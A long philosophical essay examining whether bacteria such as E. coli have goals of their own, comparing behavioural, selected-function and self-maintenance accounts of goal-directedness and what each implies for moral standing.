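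### Bedau's pendulums

The most persistent objection to Nagel's own account is that it counts things without goals as goal-directed. Bedau asks which variables have to be independent, and he finds a counterexample to almost every answer.

Requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system excludes an ordinary pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If the requirement is instead two independent forces that restore the goal state, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring the two forces to work in coordination would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, because each responds separately to the blood.

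In 1977 Nagel revised the condition to require that the match between disturbance and correction come from how the system is put together, and not from the laws of nature alone. The governor appears to meet this requirement. The marble appears to fail it, but Bedau imagines shattering the bowl. Without its sides, the bowl no longer sends the marble back, so the match depended on the bowl's structure too. It is hard to see a principled difference between shattering the bowl and disconnecting the governor.

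Rosenblueth and colleagues had a simpler way to exclude the marble. They counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplied the energy for it. A marble rolls back using energy from whatever pushed it, whereas *E. coli* uses its own energy to swim. But the candle flame also supplies its own energy, so this test doesn't exclude it. They also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, which implies that a vulture searching for a carcass isn't behaving purposefully while it glides.

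Bedau concludes that goals require value, so a thing's behaviour has a goal only if it benefits someone or something. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity. The object moves exactly as a marble in a bowl does, but its return to the bottom is good for the animal, and it seems natural to say that it serves a goal.

Defenders of the argument for bacteria hoped to show from behaviour that *E. coli* has a goal, and then to ask whether the goal matters. If Bedau is right, they must show that reaching sugar is good for the cell, or for something else that can benefit, before they can conclude that the cell has a goal. Bedau thinks that even plants have interests of their own, so he would probably accept that reaching sugar is good for bacteria, but watching them swim cannot establish it.

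### Too many goals, or none

It is also difficult to identify the goal of behaviour that fails. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that the crouching is consistent with the goal of catching a mouse, but also with the goal of catching a bird.

Even when *E. coli* reaches sugary water, its goal is uncertain, because the cell has reached both a place where more attractant binds to its receptors and a place where it can grow. Adler's mutants crowded around a sugar they could not use, which suggests that the behaviour tracks certain chemicals more closely than it tracks food. The chemicals may well be only a means of finding food, but that claim relies on what the behaviour is for, which neither plasticity nor persistence establishes.

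Sometimes the goal object does not exist. A salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched even after the stream has dried up. The stream cannot send the fish any signals, so feedback from the goal cannot be what makes the swimming goal-directed. The bacteria that lengthened their runs while an enzyme released attractant all around them were in a similar position, since there was no better place to reach.

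The natural reply, that the cat would have chased and caught a mouse if one had appeared, is difficult to make precise, as Tugby shows. If the owner offered the cat salmon, which it prefers, whenever a mouse appeared, the cat would never catch a mouse, even though it was waiting for one. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the claim trivial if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, though it was not crouching there for cream.

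Tugby points out that philosophers have had the same trouble with ordinary dispositions such as fragility. A glass in thick packaging is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. Few people conclude that fragility is unreal, and exceptions to the conditionals are not enough to show that goals are unreal either. The cream example is harder to dismiss, because even a complete list of what the cat would do might not show what it was waiting for.

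### Goals as guidance from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have developed the best current defence of the behavioural approach. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they keep plasticity and persistence and argue that a thing can have both because a larger physical structure, which they call a field, surrounds and guides it. Wherever the thing strays, it is still inside the field, so the field can redirect it.

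The field that guides a torpedo is the sound spreading from a ship, and the field that guides a bacterium is the gradient of food. Dung beetles are a more surprising case. A beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Babcock and McShea report that beetles wearing head shields that blocked their view of the night sky lost their way, while those that could see the Milky Way kept straight. The beetle needs its eyes and nerves, but these alone contain no information about which way to go.

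This account partly answers the question of which goal a thing has, because it takes the goal to be wherever the field directs the thing. Unusually, McShea and Babcock accept that a marble in a bowl is goal-directed, with gravity as its field, but only minimally. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, which depend on how many levels of guided parts a system contains and how many such arrangements run side by side. The marble has no relevant internal structure, the bacterium has a little, and the beetle has a great deal.

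Babcock and McShea concede that many things are goal-directed on their account. A hurricane is, and so is rain that runs down a bank into a lake, which means that a river that reaches the sea has a goal too. They even count a population of Arctic mosquitoes as a field that directs caribou, which move toward places where the insects are less dense. Evolving lineages also count, with their surroundings as the field, so Spiegelman's RNA population would presumably have a goal even if no single strand did.

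Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a field is no more permissive than that of a mechanism, which scientists use everywhere. That may be a good defence of the concept as a research tool, since it leads biologists to look for the external structure that guides an animal, such as the Milky Way. But Nagel thought that a concept of goals that covered nearly every process would be superfluous. Bedau would add that more levels are not enough to give a system a goal. He describes a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum, with a magnet powered by a waterfall, and finds no goal in it.

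The concession is more damaging for the moral question. McShea and Babcock say that a bacterium seems to "seek" its goal and "try" to reach it, but plainly cannot literally do either. If their account is correct, *E. coli* really has a goal, and so does a marble. Anyone who thinks that goals as such deserve consideration would have to give the marble a little consideration too, or explain why a few more levels of structure make a moral difference.

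### Whether goals are only in the observer's eye

Nagel himself once doubted that the distinction between things with goals and things without them always had an objective basis. Suppes quotes Nagel's observation that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were headed for their natural places. When physics improved, people stopped attributing goals to either.

Okasha takes this doubt further, suggesting that the processes usually listed as goal-directed may share nothing except the reaction they provoke in people. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's growth into a frog and an immune system's production of cells all look as if someone were aiming at a result or had designed the process to produce it. People then project a goal onto the process. Okasha doesn't deny that these processes reliably reach an end point, or that this regularity needs explaining.

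He gives three reasons for taking projection seriously. First, biologists outside neuroscience and psychology rarely use the term "goal-directed", though they use "function" constantly. Second, the things called goal-directed vary so much that knowing how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help a biologist understand how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

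None of these reasons is decisive. Okasha admits that biologists can attribute goals without using the word. Bird wings and aircraft wings work differently in many ways but both produce lift, so a mixed class can still be real. The psychological bias makes people's impressions unreliable, which is a reason to check them case by case. *Portia* spiders, for example, take detours to reach their prey and appear to plan the route in advance, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

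Okasha has a stronger argument against defining goals by outward behaviour. People often pursue something briefly and then give up or change their minds, so much human behaviour is neither persistent nor plastic. It still counts as goal-directed, and he thinks this is because people consciously represent what they want. If human purposes share something with other cases of goal-directedness, it is probably inside the system.

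He therefore says the projection view would fail if goal-directed processes shared an inner state that represents the end state and helps to produce the process, because they would then form a real kind. The representation need not be conscious. A system might, for instance, compare its actual state with the represented one and act to reduce the difference. Such a representation would also account for the case of the dried-up stream, since a salmon can represent a stream that no longer exists.

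The thermostat does surprisingly well on this test, because its dial position stands for a temperature and the device compares the room with it. *E. coli* compares the chemical concentrations it sensed in the last second with those from the few seconds before, and nothing known in its chemotaxis circuit stands for the sugary water the bacterium has yet to reach. Tugby doubts that simple systems can literally contain representations. Whether he is right about bacteria depends on what makes an inner state represent something, and one influential answer is natural selection.

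## Goals inherited from natural selection

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but people say that it is for pumping. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that this is because pumping, unlike the noise, explains how hearts came to exist. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander turned this idea into a theory of selected functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Neander's definition for the parts of organisms. Roughly, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors, or their relatives, pass on their genes, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for that part.

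Under this theory, the marble in the bowl has no goal, because it has no ancestors and so nothing about it has a selected function. A thermostat's switch has a function only because an engineer chose it for what it does. The flagella of *E. coli* are for swimming because ancestors that swam left more descendants.

A part can also have a function that it doesn't perform. A damaged pineal gland that cannot release the hormone melatonin still has the function of releasing it, because that is what earlier pineal glands did. Likewise, an *E. coli* mutant without CheZ tumbles all the time, but its receptors and motors are still for finding better water. This explains why a starving bacterium seems to have failed at something and a dried-up river does not. Definitions based on behaviour are hard to apply to such cases, because a broken system no longer behaves in the way that was supposed to show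 its goal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories regard the norms of function as descriptive, so saying that something "failed" to perform its function does not imply what anyone ought to do without a further premise. For example, the smallpox virus has surface proteins whose function is to enter human cells, but a doctor who stops them from doing so has not wronged the virus. Philosophers who base interests on selected functions, as John Basl does, have to defend that further premise.

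### Plankton that follow the light

Wright noticed that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton swim up and down each day. Wright said their goal was to keep the light around them constant, which an experimenter can confirm with lamps. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen in the water varies with sunlight.

Okasha corrects the biology by noting that plankton do respond mainly to light, but moving probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators. Wright's point still holds, because an experimenter with a lamp can move the plankton without moving the predators. Anyone who wanted to give plankton what they are after would have to choose between steady light and safety.

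The gap is sometimes narrower. Steady light tends to go with safety for the plankton but doesn't cause it. Okasha argues that when reaching a goal causes the benefit, selection has favoured both, and which one people call the function is partly a matter of convention. For *E. coli*, reaching the goal usually does cause the benefit, because sugary water enables it to grow. Adler's mutants were an exception, because they crowded around a sugar they couldn't use.

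### The magnetic bacterium

Teleosemantic theories hold that an inner state represents something because of what that state, or the mechanisms that produce and use it, were selected to do.

Functions seem to help explain how a state can misrepresent something, because a state can fail to do what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why a simpler theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, has trouble explaining such errors. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If anything that causes her "cat" thought is part of what the thought means, then the thought means "cat or small fox", and she has made no mistake.

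In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske looked for a very simple creature that could make such an error. He chose bacteria that live in the sea and need water without oxygen. They find it like this:

1. The cell makes magnetosomes, which are crystals of a magnetic iron mineral wrapped in membrane, and arranges them in a chain. *On the origin of microbial magnetoreception* gives an estimate that 20 crystals are enough for one well-studied group.
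2. The Earth's magnetic field turns the chain like a compass needle, and the cell turns with it.
3. The flagella push the cell along the field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down into the ground, as *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria* explains, so a cell that swims north also swims down.
4. Deeper water and mud contain less oxygen, so the cell reaches a place where it can live.

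A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria up to the surface, where the oxygen kills them. The magnetosomes could be said to have misrepresented where the safe water was. Dretske saw that one could equally say magnetosomes are for indicating the direction of the magnetic field around the cell, in which case they worked perfectly even though the cell died. Selection favoured magnetosomes for indicating low oxygen, and they did this by indicating north, so their history seems to support both descriptions.

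Dretske's solution was to require learning. A creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of signs that its inner state could mean instead. Giving the bacterium a second detector, for light, would only add to its list, and its state might then mean "north or dim". By this standard the bacterium has no state that definitely represents oxygen-free water. The requirement also seems to exclude inborn senses, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

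Millikan looks instead at whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In the bacterium, the consumer is the machinery that propels the cell. Swimming along the magnetic pull helped the bacterium's ancestors when it led them to oxygen-free water, whether or not that water lay to the north. So the pull represents the direction of oxygen-free water, and the bar magnet causes a real error.

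Critics reply that the bacteria's ancestors needed more than oxygen-free water to survive. The water also had to be free of poison, for example, so perhaps the magnetic pull represents oxygen-free, unpoisoned water. Millikan answers a similar objection about frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things, by arguing that the mechanism producing a state must be sensitive to something that carries the relevant information. The slope of the Earth's magnetic field carries information about where oxygen is scarce but none about poison.

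Neander asks what the mechanism that produces a representation responds to. A frog's eyes respond to small, dark, moving things, and have never been able to detect whether those things are nutritious. She concludes that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, not food. By the same reasoning, magnetosomes represent the direction of the magnetic field, since oxygen has no effect on which way they point. Their signal is therefore accurate even when the bar magnet leads the bacterium to its death.

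Marc Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions to this kind of ambiguity is convincing. The same dispute arises when one of Adler's *E. coli* mutants swims up a gradient of galactose. Millikan's approach suggests that the cell's internal signal wrongly indicates better feeding, while Neander's suggests that it correctly indicates more galactose. Further measurements of the cell would not decide between the two approaches.

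Real magnetic bacteria, unlike those in the philosophers' example, can also sense oxygen. Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, grew *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense* for at least ten generations under magnetic fields that imitated those of the northern or southern hemisphere. When they then put the cells in thin glass tubes with oxygen entering at one end, the bacteria gathered in a band where oxygen was scarce. The band's peak intensity was up to four times as high when the field suited the direction that most of the cells preferred. But mutants without magnetosomes also formed a band, at about the same distance from the surface, because they could still sense oxygen. If anything in such a cell represents low oxygen, the signal from its oxygen sensors is a better candidate than the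 magnetosomes.

A cell could represent where the good water is without having the goal of getting there, just as a map can show where a well is without having any goals. Okasha proposes that a real goal requires an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. David Papineau gives a similar account of desire, in which a desire is for the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing. Millikan also allows for states that describe and direct at once, so a teleosemanticist could say that the magnetic pull both indicates where the water is and directs the cell to go there.

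The pull makes the cell swim to oxygen-poor water, where it grows and divides. Selection favoured the whole sequence, so the history alone still doesn't determine whether the cell's goal is to swim, to reach the water or to leave descendants. Papineau tried to single out one effect in such sequences as the specific function, but philosophers dispute whether he succeeded.

### Paramecia and paper clips

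Jerry Fodor thought that human minds work with inner representations, and his critics asked what would stop him from attributing representations to paramecia, and then to paper clips. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes the answer Fodor gave in his 1986 essay "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations". Fodor held that paramecia respond only to properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the brightness of a light. People can also respond to properties that figure in no such laws, such as a shirt's being crumpled, and Fodor argued that a creature needs representations to do this.

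*E. coli* fails Fodor's test, since everything it is known to respond to is a chemical concentration, a temperature or something similar. But the test is doubtful. Silvers thinks counterexamples leave the arguments for it inconclusive. A person recognises a crumpled shirt by patterns of light, and laws of nature cover light, though not crumpled shirts. If a biologist may explain a paramecium's behaviour by the light that reaches it, it is unclear why a psychologist couldn't explain the person's behaviour the same way, without mentioning the shirt. Saying that the person responds to the shirt and not to the light seems to assume that the person represents shirts.

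Tyler Burge's 2010 objection is more persuasive. He argued that describing a state as a representation is worthwhile only if it helps explain something, and that it explains nothing about bacteria. Biologists can already use the chemical concentrations *E. coli* has met and the proteins it contains to predict when it will tumble. Adding that CheY "represents" worsening conditions doesn't improve the prediction.

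Artiga replies that Burge's argument begs the question. Other teleosemanticists accept a stricter standard. Peter Schulte, for example, adopts Burge's suggestion that sensory representation begins with perceptual constancy, such as the ability to see an object as the same size whether near or far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. That makes representation so common that having it looks like a poor reason for moral concern, though a defender of bacteria might welcome the result.

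An organism may be able to have a goal without representing it. Schlicht (2018) argues in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* that a whole organism can be directed at something even if no state inside it represents that thing. On his view, a creature without representations can be directed only at things that exist. A bacterium in a real sugar gradient could therefore be directed at the sugar without representing it, but a salmon swimming toward a stream that has dried up would need a representation of the stream.

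### Gene, cell and lineage

Even if selection creates goals, they may not belong to the cell. Okasha points out that functions belong to traits, while goals belong to whole organisms. Biologists can treat an organism as if it were pursuing a goal only when its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall result, usually the organism's own reproductive success. He calls this condition "unity of purpose", and organisms do not always meet it.

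In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome with genes that disrupt the development of sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm, which hurts their reproduction, but every working sperm carries the disruptive genes. Under Neander's definition, this trait has no function, because it did not help the fly's ancestors to reproduce. Under a looser definition, where a function is any effect that made a gene spread, disrupting sperm would be a function, but it would hardly be a goal of the fly.

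Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome. Some plasmids contain one gene for a long-lasting toxin and another for an antidote that breaks down quickly. If the cell divides and one daughter cell receives no plasmid, it soon runs out of antidote, and the toxin left over from its parent kills it or stops its growth. The plasmid becomes more common because cells without it die or stop growing. The daughter cell doesn't benefit, since it would have been healthy without either the plasmid or its toxin.

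Some bacteria kill themselves when a virus infects them. A virus that completes its cycle in one cell can release a hundred or more new viruses, so an early death protects the neighbours, which are often close relatives. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 when selection favours such a sacrifice. A gene for it tends to spread if

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring that the cell gives up, b is the number that its neighbours gain, and r measures how much more likely the neighbours are than an average member of the population to carry the same gene. Among identical cells r is close to 1, and c is small because the virus would probably have killed the infected cell anyway. A gene for suicide can therefore spread easily.

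The proteins that an infected bacterium uses to kill itself have a selected function, even on Neander's definition, which includes help to relatives. If a cell's goals are just the functions of its parts, one goal of an infected bacterium is to die. A decision-maker who gave weight to that goal would have a reason to help the bacterium die, which is an odd way to care about it for its own sake.

What is good for a lineage can also differ from what is good for a single cell. In a growing population of *E. coli*, a few cells go dormant more or less at random. While food is plentiful, they reproduce less than the others. If an antibiotic arrives, they may be the only survivors, and they can restart the population. Producing some dormant cells helps the lineage over many generations, but most dormant cells never meet an antibiotic and lose time they could have spent reproducing.

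For most traits these conflicts do not arise. Swimming toward food, for example, usually helps the cell, its genes and its lineage. Okasha says that treating organisms as agents usually works because they have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict. But the fact that a trait helps all three doesn't establish that the goal is the cell's rather than the genes' or the lineage's.

### Selection for copies and aiming at copies

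People often say that the goal of every living thing is to make as many copies of its genes as possible. As a description of selection this is roughly right, and a little mathematics shows why it need not describe any cell or strand. Suppose that replicators of type i make up a share pᵢ of a population, and that each leaves wᵢ copies on average. In the next generation their share is

pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ / w̄,

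where w̄ is the average number of copies over the whole population. Types that leave more copies than average become more common. If each wᵢ stays fixed, w̄ rises in every generation by

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄,

where Var(w) measures how much the types differ.

Suppose half the RNA strands in a tube are short and leave three copies each, while the other half are long and leave two. The average is 2.5 copies per strand. In the next generation, 60% of the strands are short and the average rises to 2.6. The population behaves as though something were maximising the number of copies, but no strand has to detect or represent anything for this to happen.

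Natural selection does not always raise a population's average fitness. Sperm-killing genes can spread even though they leave males with fewer working sperm, because a gene only has to be passed on more often than its rivals.

Biologists know the difference but often write as if organisms had evolutionary aims. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say the egg-eaters want the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha says the bee doesn't really want anything, and that "goal" here refers to what the behaviour evolved for. Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021) argues that this way of talking is tempting and can mislead biologists. Veit was answering the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had complained that critics of such talk gave no examples of the harm it did.

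Paul Pietroski illustrates the distinction with imaginary creatures called kimu. Some kimu inherit a mutation that makes them see and enjoy red, and these kimu climb a hill each morning to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the kimu that climb survive, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pietroski thinks it is obvious that the kimu want to see red and have no thoughts about snorf. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run to it.

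Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's inner state represents an absence of snorf. Pietroski's description seems more natural to me, at least as an account of what the kimu want. Selection can explain why a creature has a desire without being what the desire is about. The case that a bacterium aims to copy itself is even weaker, because nothing known in its chemotaxis circuit represents how many descendants it has.

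### RNA, clay and a cell without a history

If selection were enough for goals, some very simple things would have them. Neander defined functions for organisms, but if the definition extends to molecules, the sequence that Spiegelman's RNA kept as it evolved in a test tube has the function of attracting the copying enzyme. The RNA still lacks representations by Millikan's standard, which requires a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has fitted to each other. Only the RNA evolved in the tube, because the experimenters kept supplying the same enzyme.

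The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that clay crystals evolved before there was life. A growing crystal can repeat a flaw in layer after layer, and when it breaks, both pieces carry the flaw. Suppose that one pattern of flaws makes clay sticky enough to dam streams. The pools behind the dams dry out, and the wind blows clay dust into other streams, where it starts new crystals with the same flaws. Sticky clay would then spread because it dams streams.

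It is uncertain whether any real clay evolves like this, but Bedau argued in 1991 that crystals might meet all the conditions for natural selection and still have no purposes. Nothing is good or bad for a crystal, so in his view its stickiness isn't for anything. A defender of selected functions can accept that the stickiness has a function, which sounds less absurd if functions carry no moral significance. Or she can restrict functions to living things, but then she has to explain why being alive matters, and she can't appeal to selection because, by assumption, the clay has undergone selection too.

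If molecules collided by chance and formed an exact duplicate of an *E. coli* cell, it would swim, feed and divide like any other. But it would have no ancestors that survived by swimming, so its flagella would not be for swimming, and on standard teleosemantic theories it would represent nothing. Donald Davidson made the problem famous in 1987 with Swampman, an accidental duplicate of himself. A cell built in a laboratory would be a less pure example, because its makers would choose its parts for what they do and would probably copy its genes from living organisms.

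Ordinary bacteria raise a milder version of the problem. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini consider a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar. The ability may keep the cell alive from the first day, but on the selected-effects account it has no function until selection has favoured it.

Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about accidental duplicates such as Swampman are unreliable. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, although such water is impossible. Similarly, they say, history may turn out to be part of what functions and representations are, even if people can easily imagine them without it. Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics is a claim about the actual world, where Swampman does not exist.

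These replies are reasonable defences of a theory of functions, but they are much less help to anyone who wants to base moral standing on selected goals. Suppose the accidental cell has descendants, and selection begins to weed out those that swim badly. Before long their flagella are for swimming. If standing depends on selected goals, the later cells could matter morally even though the first one did not, which is very hard to believe when they are all built the same way and starve the same way.

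Other theories avoid this by not requiring ancestors. For Dong and Piccinini, a trait has a function if traits of its type regularly contribute to an organism's goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. The new sugar-digesting ability can then have a function before selection has acted on it. But because their theory starts from the organism's goals, it can't explain why the organism has any. Nicholas Shea's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, still requires a history, but a behaviour can acquire a function by having contributed to the system's own survival. If swimming had already brought the accidental cell to food and kept it alive, swimming could have a function before the cell divided.

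## Goals arising from self-maintenance

A cell soon falls apart if it stops taking in food and repairing itself, whereas a stone can last a million years without doing anything. Some philosophers and biologists think that having to act in order to exist gives the cell a goal of its own, even if it formed by accident and has no ancestors.

### From Kant to Varela

Immanuel Kant argued in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that an organism is a "natural purpose", both cause and effect of itself. A tree produces leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. The parts of a watch also work together, but no cog makes another cog, and a broken watch doesn't mend itself. *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology* notes that Kant thought people need both teleology and mechanism to understand living things. He held that people can't make sense of a tree without thinking of it as purposive,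 but he took this to be a fact about human judgement and did not conclude that trees really have purposes.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that every organism, even the simplest, is concerned with its own existence. An organism keeps its form while constantly replacing its matter, and it dies if it cannot get more. Jonas relied partly on what people know from their own bodies about needing something. That is good evidence about people, but it doesn't show that a bacterium's need for sugar has anything in common with hunger beyond the chemistry.

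When Maturana and Varela first described autopoiesis, they held that purpose exists only in an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and in *Life after Kant* (2002) he and the biologist Andreas Weber argued that a system that has to keep rebuilding itself acquires a point of view, from which some things are good for it and others bad. They held that an organism's purposes are real features of it, whereas Kant had traced them to human judgement.

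Weber and Varela kept the definition of autopoiesis but added Jonas's premise that a thing whose existence is precarious has a stake in continuing to exist. Most later work in this tradition depends on that premise or a similar one.

### Adaptivity and minimal agency

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis alone can't make anything better or worse for a living cell, because a cell either produces itself or doesn't. A starving cell still produces itself until it dies, so by this measure it is no worse off than a well-fed one. He therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. When an adaptive system is near the limits of what it can survive, it responds differently depending on whether it is moving toward or away from those limits, and it tends to turn back before reaching them.

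The idea of such limits comes from Ashby, the builder of the homeostat. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, develop it mathematically. Suppose that a cell stays alive only while its energy store e is at least 1, and that the store changes at the rate

de/dt = intake − use.

If the cell's store, e, is 5 and it takes in 1 unit an hour but uses 2, it will die in four hours unless something changes. A cell with a store of only 2 is safe if its intake stays above its use. McShaffrey and Beer treat death as the moment when a system is at the limit and still moving outward. Dying is the approach to that moment, during which the system is still alive. They show how to divide all the states of a model organism into those that lead to death and those from which it survives indefinitely.

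In that sense the first cell is worse off than the second, although it has more energy. An adaptive cell would use its four hours to swim elsewhere or switch to another food. This account doesn't refer to ancestors, so a cell that formed by accident could also be doing well or badly. But a candle flame also goes out beyond certain limits of heat and wax vapour, so having limits is evidently not enough for having a goal.

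Chemotaxis does not obviously make *E. coli* adaptive. The receptors that drew Adler's mutants to a useless sugar respond to the sugar, not to the cell's energy supply. However, *E. coli* has another receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the cell's own energy-producing chemistry. In 2010 Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated bacteria whose metabolism directly controlled their tumbling. The simulated bacteria moved toward substances they could metabolize without needing a dedicated receptor for them.

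Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde had proposed three conditions for minimal agency in 2009:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, so that the boundary does not depend on where an observer draws it.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is at least sometimes the source of changes in how it interacts with its surroundings. A bacterium that drifts with the current isn't acting, but one that swims is.
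3. Normativity: the system regulates this interaction in a way that can succeed or fail by a norm of its own, which comes from what it needs in order to continue.

A hand tremor shows why they wanted the third condition. The person's body is an individual and produces the movement, but the tremor isn't an attempt at anything. The thermostat fails the first condition because a factory made its casing, and the third because its owner chose the temperature. The RNA strand fails the second because the enzyme does the copying. *E. coli* appears to meet all three. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda quotes Barandiaran and colleagues as insisting that a proper definition must look at the system's internal organisation, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had tried to avoid.

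### Organisational closure and the candle flame

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have given the most detailed account of what to look for inside a system. They start with constraints, which shape a process but stay the same while it runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up. Over longer periods constraints wear out and need replacing. A set of constraints has organisational closure if each one depends on others in the set for its production or repair, and also helps to produce or repair others.

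A cell's enzymes, its membrane, and the membrane proteins that let in raw materials depend on each other. If one fails for long enough, the others fail too. The cell needs sugar and energy from outside, but it makes the structures that use them.

A candle flame also maintains itself, and its rising gas draws in fresh oxygen. Mossio, Moreno and Cristian Saborido argued in 2009 that a flame lacks distinct parts that contribute in different ways to its maintenance. The wick is the best candidate for such a part, but the flame slowly destroys it and cannot make another. The flame therefore lacks closure, and on their account it has no goals or functions.

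A hurricane is harder to exclude. Warm, moist air flows in over the sea and rises in the wall of cloud around the eye, where its moisture condenses and releases heat. The heat keeps the pressure low in the middle, which draws in more air. The cloud wall lasts far longer than the air passing through it stays there, so it looks like a constraint. It also depends on the inflow and sustains it. Moreno and Mossio can reply that these are aspects of one circulating flow, not separate structures that build one another. That reply is reasonable, but it makes closure depend on how one counts parts, much as Nagel's test depended on how one counted variables. A cell has thousands of distinct enzymes and a hurricane has perhaps three or four components, which looks more like a difference of degree than of kind.

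Closure is also supposed to produce norms. For Moreno and Mossio, the cell's goal is to maintain its whole organisation, and its norms are the conditions it needs to exist. Fulda objects that this makes failure all or nothing, whereas an animal can fail to catch an insect, or to cool itself slightly, and still exist. Di Paolo's adaptivity partly answers this objection, because a missed meal moves the animal closer to the limit of what it can survive. Adaptivity doesn't help with goals such as mating, because an animal that fails to mate is no closer to death.

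Fulda's other objection is more serious. Moreno and Mossio infer that a system ought to produce certain effects because it would not exist without them. A hurricane must stay over warm water to last, but nobody infers that it ought to. If closure makes the difference, they need to explain why a system that persists in a more intricate way ought to do what it needs to do to persist. I don't think they have, although closure explains very well how a cell differs physically from a flame.

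### Measuring the information that keeps a system alive

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way in 2018 to measure how much a system's persistence depends on what it "knows" about its surroundings. Let X be the system and Y its surroundings, and let p(x, y) be the probability that they start in states x and y. The measure has three steps:

1. Let both run forward to some later time, and calculate the system's viability then. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as V = −S, where S is the system's entropy, or how widely its possible states are spread. A living cell has to stay within a narrow range of states, so its entropy is low.
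2. Go back to the start and replace p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). Each state of the cell and of the surroundings is as common as before, but any match between the two is now pure chance.
3. Run both forward again. The loss of viability is the value of the information.

For example, suppose that food is equally likely to be on a cell's left or right, and that a signal inside the cell indicates the correct side 90% of the time. The cell goes where the signal points. It survives with probability 0.9 if it finds the food and 0.3 if it does not. Its overall chance of survival is

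0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

After scrambling, the signal is right only half the time, and the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

To turn this into entropy, suppose that a live cell has one possible state and a dead one is equally likely to be in any of 64, which amounts to six bits of uncertainty. With a survival chance s, the entropy is

S = h(s) + 6(1 − s),

where h(s) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the cell is alive. This gives 1.59 bits before scrambling and 3.37 after. The match between signal and food is therefore worth 1.78 bits of viability.

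The signal carries only 1 − h(0.9) = 0.53 bits about the food. To find how much of a system's information is meaningful, Kolchinsky and Wolpert remove as much of the match as they can without lowering viability, then measure what remains. If another molecule in the cell carried 0.2 bits about some harmless salt, scrambling that match would leave survival at 0.84, so 0.53 of the cell's 0.73 bits would be meaningful.

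This measure is attractive because it doesn't depend on a system's ancestry or on an interpreter. A crystal also keeps to a narrow range of states, but if it would do so in any ordinary surroundings, it has no meaningful information about them. A candle flame is harder to exclude. If many lit candles stand in different places, the position of each flame matches that of its wick. If the flames' positions were shuffled at random, most flames would be in empty air and go out. So if burning counts as survival, a flame has a good deal of meaningful information about where its wick is. The measure identifies what helps a thing persist, but anyone who thinks that persisting is a goal for the cell and not for the flame needs another reason.

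### When a cell divides or dies for its kin

If self-maintenance is the cell's goal, it is puzzling that *E. coli* divides. The cell copies all its DNA, grows to about twice its former size, builds a wall across its middle and splits. None of this is necessary to maintain a single cell. It is also unclear whether the original cell survives as one of the daughters, as both, or not at all.

The selection and self-maintenance accounts conflict more sharply over bacteria that kill themselves when a virus infects them. On the selection account, the proteins that kill the cell have performed their function, but on the self-maintenance account, the cell has failed completely.

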